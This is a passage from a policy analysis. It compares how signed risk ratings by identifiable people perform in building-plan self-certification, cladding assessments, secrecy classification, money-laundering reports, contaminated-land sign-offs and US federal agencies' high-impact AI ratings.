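Plans that go through ordinary examination have faults too. The New York City Department of Buildings reports that in fiscal 2025 city staff completed 153,551 first reviews in its new computer system and 106,759 reviews of resubmitted plans, or about 70 resubmissions for every 100 first reviews. Some plans are resubmitted several times, so the share with faults must be lower than 70%, but errors seem to be common in both examined and certified plans. The main difference may be that an examiner makes the applicant correct the faults before construction starts, while an auditor of certified plans may find them after the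 permit has been issued, if at all.

Comparing the two routes would not isolate the effect of the seal either, because a licensed professional has to prepare the drawings on both routes for all but the most minor work. The comparison would show what happens when a certificate replaces the city's examination. An engineer who knows that no examiner will catch a mistake might take more care, or might take less because probably nobody will check the plans.

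The two groups of plans also differ. In fiscal 2001, professionals certified 80% of applications on Staten Island and 14% in the Bronx, and owners may choose the faster route for simpler jobs or for ones they would rather not have examined. The city could get a much better answer by fully examining a random sample of certified plans and having the same examiners count the faults in both groups without knowing which route each plan had taken.

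To find out whether licensing or sealing makes buildings safer, researchers would have to compare structural failures in similar buildings with and without sealed designs. The New York audits provide no evidence on this, because the auditors counted faults in the plans and had almost no unsealed plans to compare.

The audits also count violations but not excessive caution. An engineer worried about losing a licence might specify thicker beams than the building needs. The owner would pay for the extra steel, but the plan would still pass an audit that checks for compliance. New York could therefore have a good deal of defensive engineering that doesn't show up in its failure rates.

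### A fault that a full examination would have missed

In December 2023, part of an apartment building at 1915 Billingsley Terrace in the Bronx collapsed. Months earlier, the owner's engineer had self-certified façade repair plans that were wrong about whether a column was structural. Buildings officials said at a city council hearing, recorded in citymeetings.nyc's *DOB's processes for auditing professionally certified plans* (2024), that a full examination would not have caught the error. Examiners mainly check zoning, life safety and escape routes, and do not consistently review whether a structure will stand up. The buildings commissioner, Jimmy Oddo, said someone would have had to stand at the site with the drawings to see the mistake.

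The city's audits of certified plans similarly cover zoning, fire protection, exits, access for disabled people and fees. Under either system, the city relies on the engineer's judgement for much of the structural design, and its audit failure rates largely don't measure the errors most likely to make a building collapse.

AI authorities could easily develop the same blind spot. An inspector who reads the exemption file for a CV tool can check that it names one of the four conditions and explains why the tool does no profiling. If the engineers have since added a "top five" list, the file may still look correct, and the inspector would have to open the tool to find the error.

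### From random audits to automatic checks

The department aimed to audit 20% of certified applications. In fiscal 2010 it selected 10,094 filings, enough to meet the target, but checked only 5,543. In 2014 and 2015 it audited 10.9% of certified applications. According to the New York City Comptroller, the department said this was because the programme had grown while the number of auditors had stayed the same or fallen. Professionals certified 26,711 applications in fiscal 2004 and 54,012 in fiscal 2015.

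The shortage arises partly because the city uses self-certification to save money on examiners, and a city with that aim will be tempted to save on auditors too. New York's Independent Budget Office estimated in 2008 that ending self-certification would require 69 more staff and cost $7.5 million a year.

City reports have sometimes hidden the shortfall against the 20% target. The New York City Comptroller found that the department's published audit rate for fiscal 2010, 24.4%, included zoning reviews and special audits, which did not count towards the target.

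In April 2016 the department replaced the 20% target with a "representative" sample based on risk, although it had not finished working out how to measure risk. It also promised to check the zoning of every new building and major alteration. The comptroller warned that the total number of audits would probably fall. By fiscal 2022, construction-code audits covered only 1.6% of applications, down from 13.4% three years earlier.

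The department told The Real Deal that it needed fewer audits because its new filing system, DOB NOW, rejected incomplete applications. Under the old system, a professional could leave out information to disguise a project and, if caught, call it an oversight. The new system requires certain sections to be filled in and offers only the options that fit the type of project.

This is a sensible way to prevent omissions, and it probably costs less than an audit. An AI database could similarly refuse an exemption claim until the provider had answered whether the tool scores or ranks people. But such software cannot check whether an answer is true, so it would accept a completed form from an engineer who mistook a structural column for a decorative one.

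Recent figures look much better, at least on the surface:

| Fiscal year | Certified jobs audited after approval | Eligible audits that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 25.5% | 5.2% |
| 2021 | 23.3% | 6.4% |
| 2022 | 21.9% | 5.1% |
| 2023 | 23.8% | 3.6% |
| 2024 | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| 2025 | 23.3% | 2.3% |
| 2026, first four months | 23.9% | 2.2% |

The 42% and roughly 2% figures are not comparable as error rates. An auditor can now accept a plan conditionally despite minor objections, and such a plan presumably does not count as a failure. The mix of audits has also changed. The New York City Department of Buildings reported for fiscal 2024, and again a year later, that its general "program audits" were on hold until DOB NOW could handle them. Zoning audits and special audits continued. That would explain how the department could audit more than a fifth of certified jobs in fiscal 2022 while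 checking only 1.6% of applications against the construction code.

The fall in failures since 2021 may be real, and software that blocks incomplete filings could well have caused some of it. But the suspended audits were the ones meant to cover a representative sample of certified plans. Without them, the city cannot reliably estimate how many certified plans are wrong.

The department's June 2025 rules still provide for program audits, along with zoning audits before acceptance and targeted audits after complaints or other evidence of trouble. The New York City Administrative Code also requires monthly audits of at least 25% of plans for certain occupied apartment buildings, including rent-regulated ones. At the 2024 hearing, officials said they wanted to choose what to audit based on the history of the property and the people involved.

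The city has also decided that some work is too risky for self-certification. Since 1 July 2025, professionals can no longer self-certify plans for underpinning, which strengthens the foundations of an existing building, or for the temporary structures that hold back soil during an excavation. Mistakes in either can damage the building next door. Researchers could now compare accidents before and after the city began examining all such plans, using other kinds of construction as a comparison group.

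### Seals without supervision

Plan stamping means sealing work that the professional neither prepared nor supervised. An audit is badly suited to finding it, because a drawing looks the same whether the engineer supervised it or sold a stamp to the person who drew it. If the drawing complies with the code, the auditor has no reason to ask who supervised the work.

A high volume of applications is one warning sign. In fiscal 2001, one applicant in Manhattan submitted 378 certified applications, about three every two working days, and the city audited 13 of them. That volume does not prove that anyone stamped plans unread, since many certified jobs are small and a large office can supervise a lot of work. But it would have been a good reason to ask the applicant to explain a few of the designs.

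A seal can also appear on a plan without its owner's involvement. The New York City Department of Buildings' January *Enforcement Action Bulletin* (2026) describes a contractor, also licensed to file applications for others, who submitted about 27 filings under an engineer's signature and seal without the engineer's knowledge. Another five filings used a seal that someone had made without the engineer's authorisation. The contractor accepted a three-year suspension of three licences. The engineer had not vouched for any of these filings, and an automatic message asking the engineer to confirm each one might have revealed this.

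*Exclusion from Limited Supervisory Check and/or Professional Certification Programs*, part of the Rules of the City of New York, allows the commissioner to take away the right to self-certify from a professional who submits unsupervised work as their own, delegates work to someone they should know is unqualified, or permits misuse of their stamp. The commissioner can also remove a professional who fails two audits within six months if both lead to revocations. The Administrative Code requires a sanction for anyone who knowingly or negligently certifies a plan that breaks the law.

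An excluded professional can still submit plans, but the city examines all of them in full. They can apply for reinstatement after a year, but then face at least six months of probation and compulsory training. If they submit another false or non-compliant certificate during probation, the city permanently excludes them. The department can also refer cases for criminal prosecution or to the state, which issues and can revoke professional licences.

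The city can use this arrangement without proving fraud in court, which is an advantage over the heavy penalties for false certificates in company accounts. An examiner takes over the checking while the sanction lasts, which protects the public. At the 10.9% audit rate of 2014 and 2015, a busy professional who certified 50 plans a year could expect five or six audits a year.

Discipline has been less common than serious faults. In fiscal 2001 the department disciplined 21 people over certified plans, 16 of whom lost the right to self-certify, although its auditors had found 638 serious problems. Some people will have been responsible for several problems, and some of the cases concerned earlier years. Many professionals now give up the right voluntarily when the department confronts them, as at least 23 did in the first nine months of 2022. The engineer in the Billingsley Terrace case received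 a two-year penalty, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Risk-based auditing and self-certified plans* (2024), and Oddo said the state board could make it harsher.

The department also uses the signer's name to decide what to check next. The New York City Department of Buildings' *Enforcement Action Bulletin* (2025) for December reports that its enforcement team audited nine certified applications by one engineer, and the *Enforcement Action Bulletin* (2026) for February reports an audit of 12 by another. The team found major breaches of the code in both sets. The department can use such audits to remove a careless signer from the programme, but they provide little evidence of how the average signer performs.

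The code applies the same sanctions to a licensed professional who knowingly orders another to certify a non-compliant plan, and to a supervisor who knows of this and fails to prevent it. But a developer who pressures an engineer has no right to certify plans, and so can't lose it. Under a similar AI rule, a product manager who pressed the compliance officer to call a ranking tool exempt would face no sanction unless the rule also covered people who don't sign.

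## Signed risk ratings in other fields

New York's auditors looked for plans that broke the rules, not for needless caution, so we can learn little about overclassification from their records. Other fields offer more evidence. Critics have long complained of excessive caution in rating the fire risk of British flats, classifying American state secrets and reporting suspicious bank transactions, and in each case an identifiable person makes the decision. But in Massachusetts, where a licensed professional signs off on the clean-up of contaminated land, critics usually complain that the signer was too lenient.

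### Rating the walls of a block of flats

In June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats with combustible cladding, and killed 72 people. Mortgage lenders then wanted to know which other blocks had walls that could burn. In December 2019 the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) and two lenders' associations agreed on a standard form, EWS1, according to RICS's *EWS1 consultation summary and response*. The building's owner commissions a qualified professional, who assesses the external walls and signs a rating.

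The difficult choice is between B1 and B2. According to the Fire Protection Association's *Cladding removal*, both mean the wall clearly contains combustible materials. B1 means the risk is low enough to leave the wall alone, while B2 means the building is not adequately safe and needs work. RICS's *Frequently asked questions* says the form is for lenders and valuers and is not a life safety certificate. But a B2 rating could leave residents unable to sell their flats and facing large bills.

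A professional who wrongly signs B1 risks a negligence claim for far more than the fee if there is a fire. One who wrongly signs B2 presumably has less to fear, because other people pay for the repairs and it is hard to prove that the wall would have been safe without them. Professionals carry indemnity insurance against negligence claims, but cover for this work was a problem. The Scottish Government's *Ministerial Working Group on Mortgage Lending and Cladding* (2021) records the view that people needed to know how to find an assessor who was both qualified and insured.

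The best-known figure for adverse ratings comes from the Leasehold Knowledge Partnership, a group that represents flat owners. Its *LKP survey of EWS1* reported that 90% of the sites needed remedial work. According to the Fire Protection Association, only 13 respondents had a form that called for no work, so the 90% is probably based on about 130 completed forms. Another 124 respondents were still waiting for a result.

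This isn't a rate of overclassification, because some of those walls were dangerous. It may also be a poor estimate of how often professionals gave adverse ratings, because owners were more likely to need a form if their building looked suspect, and residents with bad news had more reason to answer a survey. The government's account was very different: Jenrick, then housing secretary, told Parliament in *Proportionality in building safety* (2021) that the vast majority of buildings up to six storeys for which lenders wanted a form needed no work. Nobody appears to have had independent experts re-rate a random sample of buildings, so both error rates are unknown.

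Jenrick had asked four experts whether the market had become too cautious. Their *Independent Expert Statement on Building Safety* (Hackitt, Knight and colleagues, 2021) found no evidence of a systemic fire risk in blocks of flats. Of the 176 people who died in home fires in 2020, ten died in blocks of four or more storeys. In the taller blocks, 7% of fires spread beyond the room where they started, compared with 14% in houses and converted flats.

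These figures make it unlikely that most blocks are dangerous. But they cover all flats, not only those with combustible walls, and disasters like Grenfell are too rare to show up in one year's deaths, so we cannot use them to judge whether a particular B2 rating was wrong. Some of the caution also came from government guidance, which in January 2020 had extended concern about cladding to buildings below 18 metres, and an assessor who followed it was not being defensive.

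The experts recommended that lenders stop requiring the form for buildings below 18 metres, and that assessors not presume a significant risk to life without evidence. They also wanted an audit of fire risk assessments to catch excessive caution. This is unusual, since most later checks in auditing and engineering look for ratings that are too favourable. The government promised to explore the audit proposal. Inside Housing's *Government urges review of completed EWS1 checks for buildings under 18 metres* reports that ministers also wanted owners to have existing forms reviewed.

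Jenrick also announced state-backed indemnity insurance for assessors and asked them in return to propose only strictly necessary work. In the earlier calculation, an indemnity made the over-cautious signer less cautious but left them little reason to examine anything. The insurance could have the same weakness unless somebody checks the assessments.

The later guidance, PAS 9980, addresses the judgement itself. The British Standards Institution published it in 2022 as a method for appraising the fire risk of external walls, and Fire Safety Matters' *Position on lending and EWS 1 Forms outlined* reports that RICS expects assessors to follow it. A reassessment under PAS 9980 can change a building's rating, but counting changed ratings would not show how often the first assessors were wrong. If a B2 becomes a B1, the first assessor may have been too cautious or may have correctly applied a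 stricter standard.

Lenders were slow to follow the advice. The UK government's *EWS1 or equivalent Lender Data on Mortgage Valuations for flats* shows that in the last quarter of 2024 lenders still required a form for 25% of valuations in buildings of five or six storeys. The government had told them in 2021 that they did not need one, but they would still bear the losses if a building turned out to be dangerous.

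### Marking a document secret

American officials who classify information for national security also have to identify themselves. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, requires a classified document to carry the classifier's name and position, or a personal identifier. An official who makes the original decision to classify must also give a reason. Most classified documents are derivative, meaning that someone has reused information already classified elsewhere and carried over its marking. Those people must identify themselves too.

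Under the order, officials should not classify information if they have significant doubt about the need to, so the threshold as written favours openness.

Document reviews suggest that many officials apply a different standard. In 2006 the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the classification system, audited records that agencies had withdrawn from the open shelves of the National Archives because they considered them classified. It sampled 1,353 of more than 25,000 records and judged 24% of the withdrawals clearly inappropriate and another 12% questionable. These figures predate the 2009 order, and they are a poor guide to new documents because most of the records were decades old.

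The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 required agencies' inspectors general to check for overclassification. The Defense Department's inspector general reported in 2013 that some documents were overclassified and that others carried incorrect handling restrictions, which could stop officials from sharing them. The Justice Department's inspector general found no sign of widespread misclassification, but did find unclassified information marked as classified and many errors in the markings.

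Adding the two kinds of fault together can exaggerate such findings. A document that lacks the classifier's name is wrongly marked, but its contents may well need protection. Similarly, if an AI exemption file cites the wrong condition for a CV tool, the tool may still be exempt.

The inspectors also started from documents that officials had classified, so they could find needless secrecy but not secrets that someone had failed to mark.

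Goitein and Shapiro (2011), in *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability*, blame overclassification on incentives. An official who fails to protect a secret can lose a job or a security clearance, and a leak can lead to prosecution. Officials almost never face consequences for classifying too much, although the executive order allows agencies to punish it. Fear of punishment is probably only part of the explanation, because officials can also use secrecy to hide embarrassing facts, and marking everything the same way saves time.

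Some caution may be justified, because exposing an intelligence source can do far more harm than withholding a routine memo. But if officials mark nearly everything secret, readers can no longer tell which documents need the most care.

Goitein and Shapiro proposed that classifiers explain their decisions on a short electronic form, that inspectors general audit individual classifiers, and that repeated overclassification have consequences. They also wanted to protect officials who decide in good faith not to classify information in an ambiguous case. Their plan would therefore discourage needless secrecy and make officials less afraid of disclosing too much. Stronger penalties for any wrong decision would have added to that fear.

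### Reporting a customer to be safe

Takáts's model predicts that banks facing large fines will report too much. British law goes further by making an individual, the bank's nominated officer, criminally liable for failing to make a required report. The officer receives colleagues' suspicions about customers and decides whether to send a suspicious activity report to the UK Financial Intelligence Unit, part of the National Crime Agency (NCA). The courts have set a low threshold for suspicion. A person need only think there is a "more than fanciful" possibility that the relevant facts exist.

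There are two kinds of report. One is a required disclosure, which must be filed by law when someone suspects money laundering. The other is a consent request, which a person files to get permission to go ahead with a transaction. Filing it protects that person from a laundering charge, but the bank has to pause the transaction while it waits for an answer.

The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, published the first independent analysis of these reports in *Anti-money laundering* (2019). The researchers read five full days of consent requests and a random sample of required disclosures. They checked whether each report showed suspicion as the courts define it, and whether it included any objective reason for that suspicion.

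| Type of report | Reports read | Showed no suspicion | Gave an objective reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent requests | 563 | 14% | About 53% |
| Required disclosures | 100 | 13% | 32% |

Some of the unnecessary reports look defensive. One bank asked for consent to a payment of less than £100 to an ordinary shop in Amsterdam, because the customer might buy lawful items that a drug user could use. The customer could not access the account until the unit consented. In another case, a British professional from an ethnic minority wanted to buy a property with money from their parents' home country and had documents showing where the money came from. The bank reported the transfer because it had never dealt with a transaction from that country.

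Still, 14% is lower than the complaints about over-reporting would suggest, probably because the legal threshold is so low that a report about innocent money can be correct. The law firm Dickson Minto told the Law Commission that almost all the reports it was required to make concerned matters it thought were of no general use to the NCA. Similarly, if legislators define "high-risk" AI very broadly, many cautious ratings will be legally correct, and the burden they create will not appear in any count of overclassified systems.

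The sample has other limits. The researchers judged the text of each report, so a report would count as an error if the officer had good grounds but explained them badly. They also could not tell which money was criminal. In 2017–18 the unit refused consent for only 1,291 of 22,619 requests, or 5.7%, and later granted 440 of those. But the other requests weren't necessarily false alarms, since a report can give the police useful information even if the payment goes ahead.

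A sample of reports also can't show how many suspicious transactions went unreported. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, found in 2018 that many British sectors reported very little. One breakdown in the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes* covers 848,036 reports for 2024–25, of which 3,392 came from the legal sector and 890 from property firms. These numbers suggest that personal liability has not made everyone report every suspicious transaction, but they don't prove that lawyers and estate agents missed anything, because banks handle far more transactions.

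Nominated officers told the Law Commission that fear of prosecution often overrode their rational judgement. This is the most direct evidence of defensive classification in any of the four fields, though people subject to a penalty have an interest in criticising it. The Law Commission also blamed the low threshold and widespread confusion about the law, and did not try to separate these causes. Liability can't easily explain why the number of reports doubled over the decade before the review, since the offences dated from 2002.

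An officer risks almost nothing by filing a needless report. The Proceeds of Crime Lawyers Association told the review that courts protect a bank from its customer's claims if the suspicion was genuine, even without reasonable grounds. The customer, however, can lose access to their money. One barrister was locked out of both personal and business accounts around Christmas, had £20 in cash, and needed an urgent court order to get at the money.

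The Law Commission recommended official guidance on suspicion, a better reporting form and regular analysis of the quality of reports. The Home Office's *Response to Law Commission review of the SARs regime* (2024) accepted 13 of the 19 recommendations at least in part, rejected a duty to issue guidance and a review of the threshold, and left the officers' personal liability unchanged.

The government instead exempted some small transactions. About 22% of the sampled consent requests involved less than £1,000. The Law Commission had advised against a general minimum, but in January 2023 the government raised an existing exemption for certain institutions from £250 to £1,000, and later legislation added exemptions for other firms. The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report 2024* says that consent requests then fell without markedly affecting the value of assets denied to suspected criminals,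 and that the number of refusals rose.

That is encouraging, but the value of assets is a weak test because payments under £1,000 could never have added much to it. The rise in refusals is better evidence that the unit was spending its time on more useful cases. The Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026) gives 57,666 requests for 2024–25, more than twice the number in 2017–18, and a record £382.6 million denied.

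### Declaring contaminated land clean

In Massachusetts, a landowner with contaminated soil or groundwater hires a licensed site professional. This private consultant oversees the clean-up and signs opinions on whether the site still poses a significant risk. The state's Department of Environmental Protection (MassDEP) manages few sites itself. MassDEP (2012) counted about 500 of these professionals, who handled about 1,500 new sites and spills a year.

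Licensed professionals who assess sites for contamination are in a similar position to a compliance officer who rates the risk of an employer's CV tool. The client wants to hear that the site is clean, has to pay for further work if it isn't, and can hire someone else next time. An assessor who gives a false opinion can face a complaint to the licensing board.

State law requires MassDEP to audit 20% of the sites that submit a fee, according to NEIWPCC (2025), a body that coordinates water protection among north-eastern states. The authorities in the other three fields have no legal duty to check a set share of the work. MassDEP's *Authority, Mandate, and Funding for Audits* describes three levels of audit. At Level 1, staff review the documents using a standard checklist. Level 2 examines a particular part of the work and may include a site inspection, and Level 3 covers the whole file.

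MassDEP's *Notifications* lists more than 61,000 audits since fiscal year 2000, of which 86% were Level 1, the lightest kind. But the department also visits many sites. Alexander's *Closing Thoughts on the 2016 Audit & Enforcement Training* estimates that about 12% of the sites closing in a year have a Level 2 audit and another 10% have a Level 3 audit.

The published failure rates come from two groups with opposite interests. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) campaigns against private supervision of clean-ups, and the LSP Association (LSPA) represents the site professionals. Both used the state's own audits.

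| Period | Audits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2005 | Level 3 | 25% passed, 71% needed follow-up, 9% had to be retracted |
| April–June 2007 | 30 at Level 3 | 70% had serious violations |
| April–June 2007 | 89 at Level 2 | 27% did not comply |
| Fiscal 2011 | 368 at Levels 2 and 3 | 36% did not comply |

The first row comes from PEER's *State Audits Find Three-Fourths of Toxic Clean-Ups Deficient*, the next two from PEER's *New Jersey Model for Privatized Toxic Clean-Ups Fails Audits* (2008), and the last from LSPA's *Lessons from the FY 2011 NOAFs* (2014).

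The two groups' figures conflict less than they seem to. Across all 119 audits in 2007, 45 (38%) found violations, close to the 36% in fiscal 2011. The 70% figure is high largely because officials choose sites for a Level 3 audit when an earlier check has raised concerns. PEER also reports that fewer than half of audited clean-ups needed more work in 1994–2000, compared with 71% in 2005, and concludes that the work got worse. It may have, but a change in how officials chose sites could produce the same trend.

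None of these percentages is an error rate for all signed opinions, but they give a rough lower limit. If the state inspects 22% of closing sites and 36% of those don't comply, about 8% of all closing sites have a known violation. This estimate combines figures from different years, and some Level 2 audits are of sites that are still active. Most of the other sites will have had only a document check, which can miss contamination that nobody tested for.

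Some violations were serious. At one petrol leak, nobody had ever sampled the only monitoring well on the side towards which the groundwater flowed. At a former landfill, none of the soil samples had been tested for asbestos. Other violations were legal slips. About 39% of the notices of noncompliance in fiscal 2011 involved a land-use restriction, and a common fault was a later deed that did not mention the restriction. The professional had often left the project by then, so more care before signing would not have helped.

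Most of the substantive errors were on the lenient side. According to PEER, the most common violation in the 2007 Level 3 audits was a failure to establish the extent and concentration of the contamination. A site with that fault may be dirtier than the signed opinion suggests. But the audits check whether a clean-up protected people adequately, not whether the owner dug up more soil than necessary, so overclassification goes undetected, as it did in New York.

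The signer's risk of punishment appears small. In fiscal 2012 MassDEP brought 21 of its more serious enforcement cases and referred one or two of about 500 professionals to the LSP Board, which licenses them. Two of the cases in MassDEP's 2016 training led to penalties, which the landowners paid because their own work on the site had broken the restrictions. The board can suspend a licence, though. In February 2026 it suspended one professional's for 18 months after MassDEP alleged that the person had failed to recognise an imminent hazard in a home and made misleading statements in several opinions. The professional did not admit any violation.

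MassDEP has tried to reduce errors mainly through feedback. It publishes its checklists, and in some training sessions professionals have used them to audit a colleague's anonymised report. Nearly 400 people attended the 2016 sessions. LSPA's *Loss Prevention Newsletter* (2013) reports that the department also planned to focus more of its audits on the investigation stage, to find gaps in the assessment early. These measures give signers some of the feedback that forecasters received in the tournament described earlier, though nobody appears to have measured whether errors fell.

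### Who pays for the cautious rating

The threshold formula predicts that signers will lean towards whichever error costs them less. The four fields broadly fit:

| Field | Signer's cost if the rating is too low | Signer's cost if the rating is too high | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWS1 forms | Negligence claim, perhaps uninsured | Little | No routine audit; experts proposed one in 2021 |
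| National security | Discipline, or worse if a secret gets out | Penalties exist but are rare | Inspectors sample classified documents |
| Suspicious transactions | Criminal prosecution | Almost none if the suspicion is genuine | Occasional reviews of reports made |
| Massachusetts land | Loss of licence, though rarely | An unhappy client, who pays for the extra work | Required audits, which look for inadequate work |

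The fields differ most clearly in who bears the burden of caution. Needless bank reports burden customers, and needless secrecy burdens the public. A building's owner hires the EWS1 assessor but could often pass the repair bill on to residents. Massachusetts is the only case where the person who hires the signer also directly bears the cost of a strict rating, and the only one where the known errors tend to be too lenient.

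AI classification under the EU's rules looks most like the Massachusetts case, because the company that employs the compliance officer also has to carry out the duties that follow from a high-risk rating. On this evidence, underclassification would be the greater danger unless the officer's personal penalty was large enough to outweigh the employer's wishes. A very large penalty could make the officer behave more like a nominated officer in a bank.

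This pattern may partly reflect which errors people looked for. Massachusetts auditors search for inadequate clean-ups and find them, while the American inspectors searched for needless secrecy. The contrast might be weaker if each group had also searched for the opposite error.

We also can't tell from these fields whether signing caused the caution or the leniency, because none has a clean comparison with similar ratings that nobody signed. Professionals have signed EWS1 forms since the scheme began, so there are no earlier unsigned forms to compare. British nominated officers face both personal liability and a low reporting threshold, which makes the effect of either hard to isolate. According to PEER, public agencies oversee clean-ups in most other states, so Massachusetts differs from them in both who supervises the work and who signs for it. The American secrecy rules came closest to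 a usable test when the 2009 order first required derivative classifiers to identify themselves. But the same order also required regular training, so even a careful before-and-after study of their documents could not have separated the effects of the two requirements.

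## AI rules that already name a responsible person

Some AI rules make a particular official or executive accountable for decisions about risk. The largest public record of these decisions comes from American federal agencies, which must list their AI uses every year and mark the most consequential ones.

### Who can say "not high-impact"

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for federal agencies' use of AI in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum also known as M-25-21. The memorandum defines high-impact AI as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. A system can be high-impact even if a human makes the final decision.

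The memorandum lists 15 purposes for which AI is presumed to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and screening applicants for federal jobs. An agency that used the CV tool to rank applicants would probably start from that presumption. But the list covers only AI that is a principal basis for a decision, so an official can avoid the presumption by arguing that the tool merely informs the person making the decision.

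To rule out a presumed case, "an appropriate agency official must submit written documentation" to the agency's Chief AI Officer. OMB does not specify the official's rank or require a signature. The Chief AI Officer can overrule the decision at any time and must show it to OMB on request.

The previous memorandum, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, was stricter. Only the Chief AI Officer could rule out a presumed case, and the officer could not delegate that decision. The officer had to base it on a documented risk assessment of the particular system and report it to OMB within 30 days.

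| Decision | Who makes it | What that person vouches for |
|---|---|---|
| A presumed case is not high-impact (old rule) | Chief AI Officer | The category |
| A presumed case is not high-impact (current rule) | "An appropriate agency official" | The category |
| The agency can accept a high-impact system's risks | An individual, who must sign | The system |
| A high-impact system can skip a safeguard | Chief AI Officer | That the safeguard would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations |

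The impact assessment must include "a signature from the individual accepting the risk". Before signing, that person receives comments from a reviewer who did not help develop the system. But agencies need this assessment only for systems they have already rated high-impact. As with the EU's declaration of conformity, nobody has to sign for systems left out of the high-risk class.

### What the inventories show

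Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in 2025 and rated 445 of them high-impact, 215 of those at the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). These figures exclude the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that the high-impact share was 12.3% in 2025, down from 16.5% in 2024, when agencies used the older labels "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting". Some of the fall comes from a change in NASA's reporting. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425, mainly because it began listing research projects, and rated only one of them high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be 13.9%.

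Following the same systems from one year to the next is more informative. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses by agency and name. Of those that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 kept a high-impact rating and 32 lost it, while eight others gained one. The downgraded systems included machine learning tools for triaging threats at FBI field offices. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the system was not a principal basis for a decision.

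This looks like a threshold shift towards lower ratings, but we can't tell whether the change of decision-maker caused it, because OMB changed the wording of the test at the same time. According to Brookings, the 2024 inventory covered systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes, an easier test to meet than being a principal basis for a decision. Agencies may also have changed some systems, or corrected ratings that had been too cautious.

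The differences between agencies are much larger. These counts come from AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which rebuilt the register from OMB's data file:

| Agency | Reported uses | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
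| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |

Some of this variation is to be expected, because departments with identical standards would still report different shares of high-impact systems if they used AI for different things. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, while much of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) funds research, regulates and administers programmes. NASA told FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, that most of its systems were still in research. We also don't know whether Veterans Affairs classified its own systems correctly. Its high-impact list includes a voice bot for call centres, which another agency might have rated lower.

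Someone would have to examine individual systems to find errors. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* describes several at HHS that deserve a closer look, though it says the inventory does not show whether the department misclassified them. One extracts information about separated migrant families from blocks of text. HHS called it safety-impacting in 2024, but now says it is "narrowly focused on extracting key data points" and not a principal basis for any decision. HHS's reasoning is nearly the same as the argument for exempting the simple version of the CV tool, and it may be just as sound.

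Another HHS system processes reports about the safety of migrant children released from government care. In 2024, HHS wrote in the system's entry that it would recommend which reports staff should read first. A very similar 2025 entry, under a different title, lists only extracting data and checking that forms are complete, and HHS rates the system it describes as not high-impact. The lower rating may be correct if HHS removed the prioritising function from the system. But if HHS only removed it from the description, the system could still determine how soon someone reads a report about a child in danger.

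FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that officials across the government ruled out 110 cases presumed to be high-impact. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier policy, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision, and much easier to tell whether it is part of the process. A test based on whether AI is part of the process would put more systems in the high-impact class, but it would leave less room for honest disagreement and convenient interpretations.

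The inventory does not help outsiders find out who made a decision. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* has a field for whether a use is high-impact, but none for who decided that or who accepted the risk. It also has a field for a contact email address, which agencies may replace with a general one in the public version. An inspector who found one bad rating could not use the public inventory to look up the same official's other ratings, the way New York's buildings department does with engineers.

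Agencies also differ in how they organise the decision. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) reports that the General Services Administration has an AI safety team to review potential high-impact uses, while a small agency that supervises offenders was still developing its procedure. Some Chief AI Officers have dedicated staff, and others do the job alongside unrelated work. Requiring each of them to sign would therefore produce different amounts of checking.

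### Relabelling at the deadline

By 3 April 2026, agencies had to apply the required safeguards to their high-impact systems or stop using them. An official whose system was not ready could fix it, withdraw it, seek a waiver from the Chief AI Officer or decide it was not high-impact.

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that several agencies changed how they labeled AI systems around the deadline. The Environmental Protection Agency downgraded a records management system. The Department of Energy downgraded both of its deployed high-impact uses, which were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at a national laboratory. Veterans Affairs kept 90 deployed systems in the high-impact class and filled in their safeguard fields, but moved four others back to development or retired them.

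These downgrades may well have been correct, since an office assistant is rarely a principal basis for anything. A deadline also gives people a reason to recheck careless ratings. Still, hardly any agency used a waiver, which requires a written determination by the Chief AI Officer and a report to OMB within 30 days. Agencies must publish a summary and justification whether they waive a safeguard or rule out a presumed case. But a less senior official can rule out the case, and OMB sees the paperwork only if it asks. If a sign-off rule brings more scrutiny to one way of avoiding a duty than to another, people will tend to choose the one with less scrutiny.

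Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that the department upgraded one airport screening tool to high-impact and downgraded a few other systems. The department gave no reason for downgrading a tool called "Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity" and deleted the safeguard information it had previously entered for it. It explained another downgrade by saying that the system served as a search function for visa data and was not a principal basis for decisions.

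The unexplained downgrade appears not to meet the duty to publish a justification, whether or not the new rating is right. Reviewers can notice a missing justification without knowing anything about the system. To check the rating itself, they would need to know whether the visa search function uses its face recognition in a way that decides who gets a visa, and that information is not in the inventory.

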